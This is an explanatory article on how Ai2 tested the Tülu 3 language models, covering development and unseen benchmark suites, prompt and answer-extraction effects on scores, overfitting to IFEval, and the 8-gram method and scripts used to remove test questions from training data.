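# How Tülu 3 was evaluated and its training data decontaminated: the work of Pradeep Dasigi and colleagues at Ai2

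## What Tülu 3 is and how its tests are run

Tülu 3 is a family of large language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, first released in November 2024. The original models had 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a version with 405 billion followed. All of them start from Llama 3.1, a group of models whose parameters Meta had already released. Ai2 published the training data, training code and testing software along with the models, so outsiders can follow the evaluation in unusual detail. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole project, and Pradeep Dasigi is one of its 23 authors.

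A language model is first pretrained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. The pretrained model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant that does both, and improves particular skills such as mathematics and coding.

Tülu 3's post-training has three stages. In supervised finetuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it trains on pairs of answers to the same request and becomes more likely to produce the better of the two. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and receives a reward when its answer passes. In a talk about the project, *Open General-purpose Language Model Adaptation*, Dasigi (2025) put SFT and preference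 training at about a million examples each and reinforcement learning at 10,000 to 100,000.

Ai2 developed this recipe over about a year and a half. The first Tülu, in June 2023, used only finetuning on example answers, and Tülu 2 added DPO that November. For Tülu 3, the team wanted to beat Meta's post-training while starting from Meta's base model. Tülu 3 70B and Meta's assistant, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, share the same pretraining, so a real difference in skill between them must come from what each team did afterwards.

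### Benchmarks and how they mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run benchmarks after almost every change to a model. In *Lecture 12* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert told students that every training decision the course covers, from the mix of data to which version to release, depends on benchmark scores.

Such decisions can rest on small differences in score. To choose a method for the preference stage, the Tülu 3 team tried several on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. Dasigi showed the results. The model scored 55.7 after SFT, before any preference training. The best run of ordinary DPO lowered that to 55.2, and the best run of PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm, lowered it to 55.5. A variant of DPO that corrects for the length of the answers reached 57.3, a gain of 1.6 points over the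 SFT model, and the team adopted it.

A gain like that can be illusory for two reasons. The first is contamination, which means that the training data contains test questions or near copies of them. A model trained on a question may be able to reproduce the answer without being able to work it out. The second is overfitting to the benchmark, which can happen without any leak. A team tries many variations and keeps the ones that raise the score, and some of those suit the benchmark's particular questions or format without improving the underlying skill. Tülu 3's design exposed it to overfitting because its RLVR stage trained on material similar to three of the tests used during development, two in mathematics and one in following precise instructions.

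The team dealt with contamination by searching its training data for test questions. To guard against overfitting, it also kept a second set of benchmarks and did not look at the scores on them until the models were final.

### Who did the work

Nathan Lambert is listed first on the paper, and a note below the list describes Tülu 3 as a team effort. The authors came from Ai2 and the University of Washington. Seven are marked as core contributors. Dasigi is not one of them, and is listed second to last, before Hannaneh Hajishirzi. Senior researchers are often listed last in computer science, but the paper does not say that the order has that meaning here.

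The statement of contributions is more informative and lists Dasigi under three headings: evaluation and decontamination (the removal of test questions from training data), release, and mentoring. Names under each heading are alphabetical, so their order doesn't indicate who did most. The statement shows that Dasigi worked on the testing and the data search, but not that Dasigi led either one or invented a particular method.

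In *Farewell Ai2*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects about leaving the institute in 2026, Lambert recalled rounding up colleagues in the summer of 2024 for a large post-training effort, and called the result one of several "generational team efforts". A short biography on the conference-talk site Underline describes Dasigi as a senior research scientist at Ai2 with interests across the post-training pipeline. Dasigi's other work at the time included HREF, a test of instruction following that became one of Tülu 3's unseen benchmarks. The bibliography dblp lists Dasigi as the last of its four authors.

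### The toolkit

Lambert and colleagues wanted their evaluation to be reproducible, to measure how well the models handle tasks that played no part in development, and to use a setup, including the wording of prompts, that is fair to a wide range of models.

A benchmark's name leaves most of the testing procedure unspecified, which makes scores harder to reproduce. The dataset supplies questions and correct answers, but evaluators must also decide what instructions to give, whether to include solved examples, whether the model should reason before it answers, and how a program will find the answer in the output. These choices make up the task formulation.

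Lambert distinguishes two methods of scoring. In the first, the tester compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write anything. This suits pretrained models that cannot yet answer in a tidy format. In the second, the tester lets the model write a response, extracts the answer and checks it against the correct one. The second method is closer to ordinary use and has been standard for post-trained models since about 2024, but the extraction can fail even when the model's answer is right.

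Ai2's remedy for the Tülu 3 project was OLMES, the Open Language Model Evaluation System. It is an open-source program that builds on the evaluation harness from EleutherAI, a research group whose software many laboratories already used. OLMES stores each formulation as a named configuration, and a single command runs it. The instructions from Ai2 give this example:

`olmes --model olmo-1b --task arc_challenge::olmes --output-dir my-eval-dir1`

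The command tests a small Ai2 model on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The part after the double colon selects the variant of the task. Tülu 3's settings have the suffix `tulu3`, so a researcher checking a published score can use the same prompt and scoring rule without reconstructing them from an appendix. The program also saves the results for each question, including the probabilities the model assigned. Researchers can use these records to see whether a low score came from wrong answers or from right answers that answer extraction missed.

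The suffix `olmes` in the example can be confusing because OLMES is the name of both a toolkit and a standard. Yuling Gu, later a Tülu 3 author, and colleagues published the Open Language Model Evaluation Standard earlier in 2024. It is a set of documented choices about how to format and score certain benchmarks. The toolkit is software that can apply those choices, the ones made for Tülu 3, and others. According to Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), the institute wrote the standard because papers were scoring the same models on the same benchmarks in different ways, so claims about which model was best often could not be reproduced.

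### How far a prompt can move a score

A score on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, can come from different procedures. The usual test for a pretrained model shows it five solved questions and then asks a sixth. Tülu 3's version gives no examples (a "zero-shot" prompt) and tells the model to summarize its reasoning before choosing an answer. The exact wording of a prompt is also easy to lose track of. The one that Lambert displayed in 2026 as Tülu 3's MMLU prompt differs from the one in the paper's appendix. A stored configuration identifies the prompt that a published score depends on.

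To score a response on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a program has to find the final answer in a page of working. Models present that answer in different ways, partly because of their training data. Lambert gives the example of two public datasets, NuminaMath, which puts the final answer in a typeset box, and MetaMath, which introduces it with the words "The answer is". Training on both can give worse results than training on either one. The Tülu 3 team used a more tolerant extraction rule, which it named "flex", and found that the choice of rule changed MATH scores by up to 10 points for the same responses. A tolerant rule may credit an expression that the model didn't choose as its final answer, while the strict rule clearly penalized models for how they formatted their answers.

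Scores varied more on DeepMind Mathematics, a set of computer-generated problems. Lambert and colleagues found that changing the prompt raised the score of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 18.0 to 45.9, and that of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B from 21.2 to 54.7. Some weaker models scored lower after the same change.

The choice of prompt matters when comparing models because it affected their scores unevenly. Qwen led Gemma by 3.2 points with one prompt and 8.8 with the other, and the models whose scores fell lost ground to both. Whoever picks the prompt therefore has some influence over the ranking, even without intending to favor any model.

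Fixing the prompt and publishing it is enough to make a score reproducible, and it lets a team compare two versions of its own model under the same conditions. It is not enough to make comparisons between laboratories fair. A team that works with the same prompts for months will tend to produce a model that handles them well, while a competitor's model is run on them for the first time in the test itself. The Tülu 3 team tried to reduce this advantage by testing its prompt formulations on a range of outside models before settling on them.

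### The case of Qwen and DROP

DROP is a reading test whose questions require counting, subtraction or similar reasoning about facts in a passage. In the Tülu 3 results, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scores 77.0 on DROP, while Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, which is about the same size and generally comparable, scores 34.2.

It is hard to believe that Qwen reads less than half as well. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest values in their tables to formatting failures, where a model did not put its answer in the form the scoring rule expected, and Qwen's low score fits that explanation. Lambert later cited research in which a formatting mismatch took a model from 60% to nearly zero, and said it is far easier to lose performance with a prompt than to gain it.

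In the headline comparison, Tülu 3 70B averages 3.4 points higher than Qwen 2.5 72B across the development benchmarks. Excluding DROP from both averages reduces that lead to about 0.1 points.

DROP is meant to measure reasoning over text, and Tülu 3's suite already has a separate benchmark for following precise instructions. When a model loses points on DROP for ignoring the required format, the average counts a formatting failure as a reasoning failure, and here that was enough to turn a tie into a clear win. There is some case for keeping the score as it is, since every model faced the same test and a model that ignores the format will also cause trouble for a programmer who needs its output in a fixed form. The comparison with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct does not have this problem, because Meta's model did well on DROP. The team therefore met its fairness goal for some competitors but probably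 missed it for at least one important one. To the team's credit, the paper includes the scores for each benchmark, since the average alone would have hidden the problem.

Scores for closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's service, also call for caution. According to footnotes to the paper's main results table, the team estimated some of these scores statistically and took others from other reports. The estimates are not test results, and the borrowed scores depend on the prompt and extraction rule used by whoever ran the test. The DeepMind Mathematics numbers show how much those choices can matter. Comparisons between Tülu 3 and other open models deserve more weight because the team could run those models itself.

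### What Ai2 uses now

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced a newer family of open models from Ai2's next large post-training effort. The team, which again included Dasigi, studied the noise in benchmark scores. Models of that generation usually choose each word by sampling from a range of likely ones, so a second run of the same test gives a slightly different score. Lambert reported that during this work the team ran 14 models three times each and calculated the standard deviation for every benchmark. It was 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.22 on MMLU.

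Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces the noise in its scores. The Olmo 3 team averaged ten runs of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, which changed it from one of the noisiest tests to one of the most stable, with a standard deviation of 0.29. For problems from the AIME mathematics contest, the team averaged 32 attempts. The computation required grows in proportion to the number of runs. As a rule of thumb, Lambert treats a gap of about one point between scores announced by two laboratories as noise.

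In June 2026 Ai2 released olmo-eval, a successor to the OLMES toolkit that builds on the OLMES standard. (Ai2's older *OLMo-Eval* is a separate program.) Ai2 designed the new program to help developers check whether the latest change to a model in development helped. It reports each score with a standard error and a minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference that can be reliably distinguished from chance. It can also compare two versions of a model question by question.

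Comparing two versions of a model question by question makes small gains easier to detect. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, the old version answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 710. If the two scores are treated as independent, each has a standard error of about 1.4 points and their difference has a standard error of about 2.0, so a one-point gain means very little. Now suppose the records show that the versions disagree on only 30 questions, of which the new one gets 20 right and the old one 10. The other 970 questions contribute nothing to the difference, and its standard error falls to about 0.55 points. The same gain is then stronger evidence of a real improvement, though still not conclusive. The Tülu 3 team chose its version of DPO based on gaps of about one or two points.

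When the team developed Tülu 3 in the summer of 2024, many of their tests still included solved examples in the prompt. By early 2025, Lambert says, nearly everyone had stopped including them when testing post-trained models. Leading developers now also test models as agents, which use tools over many steps. An agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and carries out its actions. The harness can affect the score more than anything else. In one environment of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with one that people had built for the purpose. Ai2's newer toolkit therefore stores the harness separately from the benchmark, so that a developer can change one and keep the other fixed.

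Lambert considers comparisons between laboratories a rough guide at best, partly because laboratories tune their prompts to their own needs and do not disclose which public benchmarks they used to guide development and which they held back. Ai2 published both lists for Tülu 3.

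## Development and unseen benchmarks, and what the unseen ones showed

The development suite has twelve entries. The team used scores on it to choose Tülu 3's data, algorithms and training settings, and to decide which saved version of a model to keep. The unseen suite has seven benchmarks, and Lambert and colleagues report that they did not examine scores on it while developing the models. Both suites cover the same skills, except for safety.

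| Skill | Development suite | Unseen suite |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU, PopQA, TruthfulQA | GPQA, MMLU-Pro |
| Reasoning | BigBench-Hard, DROP | AGIEval English |
| Mathematics | MATH, GSM8K | DeepMind Mathematics |
| Coding | HumanEval, HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench |
| Instruction following | IFEval, AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval-OOD, HREF |
| Safety | Average of six safety tests | None |

Most of the team's comparisons pair one development benchmark with one unseen benchmark for each skill: MMLU with GPQA, BigBench-Hard with AGIEval English, MATH with DeepMind Mathematics, HumanEval with BigCodeBench, and IFEval with IFEval-OOD. If a change in training improves mathematical skill, scores on both MATH and DeepMind Mathematics should rise. If only the MATH score rises, the team has probably overfitted to that benchmark.

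A model can overfit to the development benchmarks without having seen any of their test questions, so searching the training data for those questions would not reveal the problem. The team built the unseen suite to detect this kind of overfitting.

"Unseen" refers to the scores. The team knew which benchmarks were in the suite, since it excluded training datasets that overlapped with them, and five of the seven already existed. It designed the prompts and scoring rules for the unseen tasks independently of the development ones, aiming to match ordinary use more closely, and tested them on models older than Tülu 3. This independent design makes the test stricter, because familiarity with the development prompts helps little. It also means that the two benchmarks in a pair differ in format and usually in difficulty, so a model that scores 80 on one and 30 on the other has not necessarily overfitted.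 Changes between versions of a model, and gaps between competing models, are more informative than the drop from one benchmark to the other.

The evaluation has no unseen safety test, which is a serious gap. Tülu 3 8B scores 85.5 on the safety average against 75.2 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of its widest leads. Two of the six safety tests come from the same projects as WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, datasets that each supplied 50,000 training prompts. Tülu 3 8B also leads on tests from other sources, such as HarmBench, where it scores 94.7 against 82.8. But in *Open Language Model Adaptation & Reliable Evaluation*, Brahman (2025), one of Tülu 3's core contributors, listed low generalization in safety among the project's lessons.

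### Two new tests of instruction following

IFEval adds constraints to requests, such as requiring exactly three paragraphs, and a short program checks whether each answer complies. It has 25 types of constraint. IFEval-OOD ("out of distribution", meaning unlike the training material) works the same way with 52 other types, such as ending every sentence with an emoji or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. For most types, the team added the constraint to real requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, and people checked that the two made sense together. For example, an instruction to name at least 23 people does not suit a request to paraphrase one sentence that names nobody.

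HREF tests models on requests whose answers a simple program cannot check. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) hired people to write its 4,258 requests, each with a reference answer, across 11 types of task such as brainstorming, summarization and fact checking. An automatic procedure compares the tested model's answer with one from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the tested model wins.

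To choose that procedure, Lyu and colleagues collected four people's preferences on each of 1,752 pairs of answers. They measured how often each procedure agreed with the majority of three of those people, and kept the best one for each type of task. For open questions and fact checking, the best procedure measured how similar an answer is to the human reference. For brainstorming and summarization, it used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as a judge, and for the other seven types it used the same judge with the human reference in its prompt. The combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time. The fourth person agreed with the other three 67.0% of the time, and choosing at random gave 48.2%.

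The 69.4% is probably slightly too high, because Lyu and colleagues picked the best procedure for each task using the same judgments they then used to measure agreement. Using the judge with references for every task gave 67.9%. By either figure, the automatic scoring is about level with a single person, on questions where people often disagree.

HREF differs from earlier chat benchmarks in giving developers a usable score for each type of task and in keeping its test prompts private. The judge is an open model, so Ai2 can run it on its own machines without sending the prompts to another company. Developers can test their models on a public set of 430 prompts, where model scores correlate at 0.98 with those on the private set.

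Lyu and colleagues scored 37 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with 49.8 (the Tülu 3 paper gives 45.6 for the same model), and Tülu 3 70B scored 42.3. Nearly all of Tülu 3's progress came from the preference stage. The 8B model scored 17.0 after SFT, 33.2 after DPO, and 32.7 after RLVR.

The scores on the open questions are odd. The 70B model's score fell from 95.1 to 56.9 during DPO, while its brainstorming score rose from 2.8 to 51.3. An early model called gpt4all-13b-snoozy scores 90.2 on the open questions but 9.9 overall. The similarity measure may give high scores to short answers that look like the human ones, whether or not they are better.

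### Training on IFEval's constraint types

The best example of overfitting in Tülu 3 involves data the team created to improve precise instruction following. The team gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a short description of an imaginary person (a "persona") and asked for an instruction this person might write, with a constraint from one of IFEval's 25 types. This produced 29,980 training examples. Even if none of them copied an IFEval question, they gave the model a great deal of practice at IFEval's constraints.

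After settling on its SFT data, the team retrained the 8B model without the persona data. Its score on the familiar constraints of IFEval fell from 72.8 to 53.6. The persona data made no measurable difference on the unfamiliar constraints of IFEval-OOD, where the model scored 17.6 with it and 18.0 without it.

The experiment also removed the mathematics and coding problems that the team had generated with personas. Their removal is unlikely to explain the result, because IFEval fell by only 2.2 points when the team removed its mathematics data in a separate run. IFEval-OOD was not too hard to show an improvement, since DPO later raised the 8B model's score on it from 17.6 to 23.9.

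The gains from targeted data sometimes carry over to unseen benchmarks. Without the mathematics data, the model scored 8.0 points lower on MATH, a development benchmark, and 9.0 points lower on DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen one.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts and 58 constraint types, some of them from IFEval-OOD. Dasigi is one of the paper's eight authors. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Leading models of the time also did badly on IFBench, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both below 50%.

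Pyatkin and colleagues chose IFBench's constraints partly because they were challenging, so the gap between IFEval and IFBench scores may reflect difficulty as well as overfitting. Their training experiments are better evidence. They wrote 29 more constraint types for training, kept them separate from those in IFBench, and combined them with IFEval's types in reinforcement learning. This training raised the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Evidently, models can learn a more general skill if their training is varied enough. Including more of IFEval's constraint types improved IFEval scores but made much less difference on IFBench.

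Even the numbers in a constraint mattered. In one experiment, some models were trained on values outside the test's range, such as sentence limits of 20 to 40 when the test's limits were 1 to 20. They scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's range or a wider one.

The improvement on IFBench came with a drop from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, which compares chat answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In one extreme case, a model given a word problem about flower prices ignored it and repeated the required keywords over and over. Adding a reward for general quality brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back to 31.6, but the IFBench score then reached only 30.

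IFBench has since become a common test. The independent firm Artificial Analysis includes it in *All evaluations*, its list of the benchmarks it runs, and *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still treats it as the harder companion to IFEval. In December 2025, Ai2 reported in an update to its Olmo 3 announcement that 21 more days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs had improved its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model by more than 20 points on IFBench and more than 4 on IFEval. Once developers track a benchmark's score in this way, they can no longer use it as an unseen benchmark.

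### Mathematics: rewards and LaTeX

RLVR made Tülu 3's training even more similar to the development tests. Its roughly 30,000 prompts consist of 7,473 problems from GSM8K's training set, 7,500 from MATH's training set, and 14,973 requests with constraints of IFEval's types. Benchmark authors publish training sets for this purpose, and the questions are not the test questions. But the team also put the tests' standard worked examples before the mathematics problems, and when rewarding MATH answers, it extracted them with the same rule it used in testing. It then selected the final 8B model for its performance on MATH and IFEval. The model could therefore score higher by learning the format of the tests as well as by learning to reason.

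RLVR improved both formatting and reasoning, though formatting played the smaller part. Among GSM8K answers that were wrong before RLVR and right after it, Brahman reported that 13.7% were formatting fixes, such as "26" in place of "26.00", and most of the others reflected better reasoning. The gains also carried over to unseen benchmarks to some extent. For the 8B model, RLVR added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on the unseen DeepMind Mathematics, and 1.3 on IFEval and 0.4 on the unseen IFEval-OOD. These changes are small, but they do not suggest that RLVR was the main source of overfitting.

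The preference stage looks worse. DPO raised MATH scores by 10.5 points at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but changed DeepMind Mathematics scores by only +0.7 and −0.3. Lambert and colleagues think the main reason is LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires for solutions and answers. DeepMind Mathematics does not require it, and the team's prompt specifies plain notation such as `x**2`, but Tülu 3 tended to write LaTeX anyway. This often interfered with its working and also made the answer extraction fail, so the lost points reflect both a real loss of accuracy and a measurement problem.

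### Does Tülu 3 generalize well?

Lambert and colleagues conclude that Tülu 3 "generalizes well to unseen evaluations". The comparison between training stages supports this, because the stages after SFT also raised average scores on the unseen benchmarks, which had played no part in designing those stages. Across the five pairs of benchmarks, the 8B model's development average rose from 64.9 after SFT to 68.8 in the final version, and its unseen average rose from 29.9 to 32.4. The 70B model's development average rose from 78.1 to 80.7, and its unseen average from 41.0 to 44.4.

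Coding at 8B is an exception. The BigCodeBench score fell from 11.5 after SFT to 9.5 after DPO and 7.4 after RLVR. Lambert and colleagues write that the later stages improved performance on the unseen coding test, but this is true only of the 70B model, whose score rose from 12.2 to 21.6. The fall at 8B could easily be chance, because the team used a hard subset of just 148 problems. The model solved 11 problems after RLVR, down from 17 after SFT, and the standard error of that difference is about five problems if the two results are independent. The 70B model's gain of 14 problems is less likely to be chance.

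The comparison with Meta's models is less favorable. On the development suite, Tülu 3 leads Llama 3.1 Instruct 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B. On the unseen suite, it trails 34.2 to 37.4 at 8B and 47.2 to 51.3 at 70B. (The paper prints 36.4 for the 8B Llama model, but the seven scores it lists average 37.4.) At both sizes, Tülu 3 leads on only one unseen benchmark, GPQA. Its unseen averages are higher than those of Hermes 3, which was also post-trained from the same Llama base, by 34.2 to 30.7 at 8B and 47.2 to 43.1 at 70B. The claim of good generalization therefore holds for the recipe's effect on its own models, but Tülu 3's advantage over Meta's post-training did not extend to the unseen tests.

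Part of the reversal comes from the way the suites weigh skills. The development average includes safety and AlpacaEval 2, on which Tülu 3 leads by 10 to 16 points. Leaving those two out reduces the difference between the models to about half a point or less at either size. The five pairs allow a more even comparison. This table gives Tülu 3's lead over Llama 3.1 Instruct in points, with a minus sign where it trails:

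| Pair | 8B development | 8B unseen | 70B development | 70B unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPQA | −3.0 | +6.9 | −2.2 | +4.2 |
| BigBench-Hard, AGIEval | −2.9 | −4.9 | +2.0 | −2.8 |
| MATH, DeepMind Mathematics | +1.2 | −3.9 | +6.6 | −12.6 |
| HumanEval, BigCodeBench | −2.4 | −8.1 | −1.2 | −4.8 |
| IFEval, IFEval-OOD | +1.8 | −1.8 | −4.8 | −6.7 |
| Average | −1.1 | −2.4 | +0.1 | −4.5 |

When the skills are matched, most of the reversal at 8B disappears, but most of it remains at 70B, mainly because of mathematics. Tülu 3 70B is well ahead of Llama on MATH but far behind on DeepMind Mathematics, as one would expect from a model that tends to use LaTeX.

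Lambert and colleagues also point out that Meta may have used some of these benchmarks to develop Llama 3.1. If so, those benchmarks were unseen only for Tülu 3. That cannot explain Llama's lead at both sizes on IFEval-OOD and HREF, which Ai2 created after Llama 3.1 came out. HREF is the weaker evidence because its judge, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, may favor answers like its own. Programs score IFEval-OOD, where Llama leads by 26.1 to 24.3 at 8B and 34.5 to 27.8 at 70B.

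IFEval-OOD may be harder than IFEval, which would lower scores even without overfitting. This possibility weakens another of the team's conclusions, that models in general overfit to IFEval, because they base it on how far every model's score drops between the two. Harder constraints would not explain why Llama does better than Tülu 3 on the same questions.

Some of the differences could also be due to chance. The team trained the 70B SFT model three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The development averages were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. That 2.6-point spread is larger than Tülu 3 70B's final 2.1-point lead over Llama on the same suite. The team kept the best of the three runs, so the model's development score probably includes some luck that would not carry over to other tests. At 8B, five seeds gave averages between 59.8 and 60.1, so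 the seed is unlikely to explain a 3.2-point gap on the unseen suite. However, the team measured this variation on the development benchmarks, and small tests such as BigCodeBench may vary more.

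## How training data was searched for test questions

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that test questions get into training data when developers scrape public web pages containing benchmarks, and when people paste the questions into chatbots whose logs later become training data. Both routes mattered for Tülu 3 because its team relied heavily on public datasets, including compilations of older datasets and the chatbot logs in WildChat. The team therefore searched its training data for questions from both the development suite and the unseen suite.

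### The 8-gram rule

The search covers only prompts, meaning the user's turns in a conversation. Lambert and colleagues left out the answers because developers often regenerate them with another language model. But the team generally kept existing answers written by a person or a leading model, so the search would miss a test question quoted in one of those.

An 8-gram is a run of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). A token in a test question counts as matched if it lies in an 8-gram that also occurs in a given training prompt. The question overlaps with that prompt if more than 50% of the question's tokens match. All the matches must come from the same prompt, so common phrases scattered across a dataset do not count as an overlap.

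In symbols, let *q* be a test question of *n* tokens and *d* a training prompt. Let *m<sub>i</sub>*(*q*, *d*) be 1 if token *i* of the question lies in an 8-gram that also occurs in *d*, and 0 otherwise. The match score *s* is the share of tokens that match:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i(q,d)$$

The eval overlap *O* between a benchmark *B* and a training dataset *D* is the share of the benchmark's questions whose best match in the dataset exceeds one half:

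$$O(B,D)=\frac{\left|\{q\in B:\ \max_{d\in D} s(q,d)>0.5\}\right|}{|B|}$$

Here |*B*| is the number of questions in the benchmark. The team treated a dataset as contaminated if *O*(*B*, *D*) was above 2% for any benchmark in either suite.

Suppose a training prompt repeats a 20-token test question but changes the number at token 12. Tokens 1 to 11 and tokens 13 to 20 still match, and both runs are long enough to contain an 8-gram. The search therefore counts 19 of the 20 tokens as matching (95%) and finds the copy. If the prompt instead changes the numbers at tokens 7 and 14, the unchanged text is split into three runs of six tokens, each too short to contain an 8-gram. The score is then 0% and the search misses the copy, even though 18 of the 20 tokens are identical.

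The search still finds a copy of a question with 17 or more tokens if one token has been changed, but it misses a copy of any length if every eighth token has been changed. It can never match a question shorter than eight tokens. Lambert and colleagues report that their search found mathematics problems that differed from a test question only in the numbers. It can find such problems when the numbers are few or far apart, but it could miss a word problem with a quantity in every clause.

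The 2% threshold is a share of the benchmark, so larger benchmarks can have more leaked questions without exceeding it. Three matches are enough to exceed it for BigCodeBench, which has 148 problems, while HREF, with 4,258 requests, would need 86. Matches below the threshold stay in the training data. If a model would have answered half of the leaked questions correctly anyway, memorizing 2% of a benchmark adds about one point to its score, and several datasets could each add a little. The team based some of its decisions on score differences of about one point.

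### Removing datasets and examples

The team dropped every dataset that was contaminated with an unseen benchmark. If a dataset matched a development benchmark, the team dropped it only when the model did about as well without it. Otherwise the team kept the dataset and deleted the individual examples that matched test questions.

The exception is reasonable because a coding dataset with 100,000 useful examples may contain only a few leaked questions. But it lets the model's performance help decide which datasets stay, and the team measured performance on the development suite, which includes the benchmarks that had leaked. Dropping a dataset may lower a score because the dataset teaches a skill, or because it contains reworded test questions that the 8-gram search missed, and under the rule the dataset stays in either case. The rule also doesn't specify how large a drop is acceptable.

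Unseen scores are better protected, because the team removed the matching datasets whole and did not look at those scores while choosing the data.

Two intermediate versions of the SFT data came from rounds of decontamination, and Lambert and colleagues report that these rounds slightly lowered performance on the development suite. The drops could mean that leaked questions had raised earlier scores, or that decontamination had removed useful training examples.

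### The released code

Ai2 released its search scripts in open-instruct, the repository that also holds its training code. They use Elasticsearch, a search engine for large collections of text. According to the README for the scripts, the first script stores each user turn in a dataset as a separate document. The second takes each test question, retrieves the documents that share an n-gram with it, and keeps the one that covers the most tokens. With the paper's settings, the command for the second script looks like this:

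`python search.py --train_dataset_names DATASET --ngram_size 8 --match_threshold 0.5 --decontaminate`

If the user names no benchmark, the script checks the dataset against the whole Tülu 3 suite. It writes a table of contamination scores, a file of matches for each benchmark, and a copy of the dataset without the matching examples. If the user sets a threshold, the script counts each question as 0 or 1, and the average is the eval overlap defined above. Without a threshold, it averages the raw match scores, so the result is not comparable with the 2% rule.

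The README also warns that decontamination may be incomplete. Elasticsearch returns at most 100 results per query by default, so when a test question has more matches than that, some can remain in the training data. The README suggests raising the limit to, for example, 10,000 when cleaning a dataset, then searching again to check for remaining matches.

*Optimsyn* (2026), a paper on generating synthetic training data, used the same toolkit but with 5-grams and a threshold of 30%. With 5-grams, the copy with changes at tokens 7 and 14 would score 90% instead of 0%, because each unchanged run of six tokens is long enough to match. But unrelated texts share five-token phrases much more often than longer ones, so the search also flags more harmless examples.

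### Why the team chose n-grams

The team tried three ways of matching. Full-string matching looks for the complete text of a test question, so it misses a copy with even one edit. N-gram matching can still find a copy after some edits. Embedding matching uses a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so in principle this method can find a paraphrase that shares no 8-gram with the original.

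Lambert and colleagues found n-gram matching the most useful. With embeddings, they had difficulty telling a paraphrase of a test question from another question on the same topic, because either could have high similarity. Two problems about compound interest, for example, will have similar embeddings even if neither derives from the other. Deleting everything above some level of similarity would therefore remove legitimate training questions, and the team wanted its models to practice the skills that the benchmarks test.

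N-gram matching is also the most common method elsewhere. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) attributes this to the method's simplicity and ability to handle very large datasets, but notes that it misses rewording such as synonym substitution.

Yang and colleagues had already studied this weakness when the team made its choice, in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), which the Tülu 3 paper cites. They found that n-gram searches miss many reworded test questions, and that training on such questions can raise a model's score on the originals. They used similarity only to find possible matches, then had a language model decide whether each was the same question. NeMo-Skills' *LLM-based data decontamination* describes a software pipeline that follows this method.

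The second step solves much of the problem that discouraged the Tülu 3 team from using embeddings, because a language model that reads both questions can often tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. It takes more computation, and the judging model also makes mistakes. Developers can also combine methods. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) describes a cybersecurity model whose developers used the same 8-grams and 50% threshold as Tülu 3, then searched for paraphrases with embeddings.

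### How Ai2 decontaminated Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, Ai2 used the Tülu 3 toolkit on the data for all three post-training stages, again with 8-grams and a threshold of 50%. To reduce false alarms, Ettinger and colleagues added rules to ignore two kinds of match: generic phrases, which they identified by inspecting matches for each benchmark, and 8-grams made up mostly of single-character tokens, which are usually mathematical symbols.

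The Olmo 3 paper describes the threshold slightly differently from the Tülu 3 paper. It uses the share of a question's 8-grams that match, while the Tülu 3 rule uses the share of its tokens. The 20-token question contains 13 different 8-grams, and changing token 12 breaks eight of them. The remaining five are 38% of the total, so a copy that scores 95% by tokens would fall below the threshold. The toolkit counts tokens, so the Olmo 3 description is probably just loosely worded, but anyone reimplementing the rule from it would get a much weaker filter.

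Ai2 trained Olmo 3 from scratch, so it could also search the data used before post-training. It focused on midtraining, a late phase of pretraining on higher-quality data, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. A new program called decon samples n-grams at regular intervals in each document. When one matches a benchmark, decon checks the surrounding text and removes the document if enough of that text matches too. An early version failed on DROP, whose short questions refer to a long passage, so the team changed it to compare questions, answers and passages separately.

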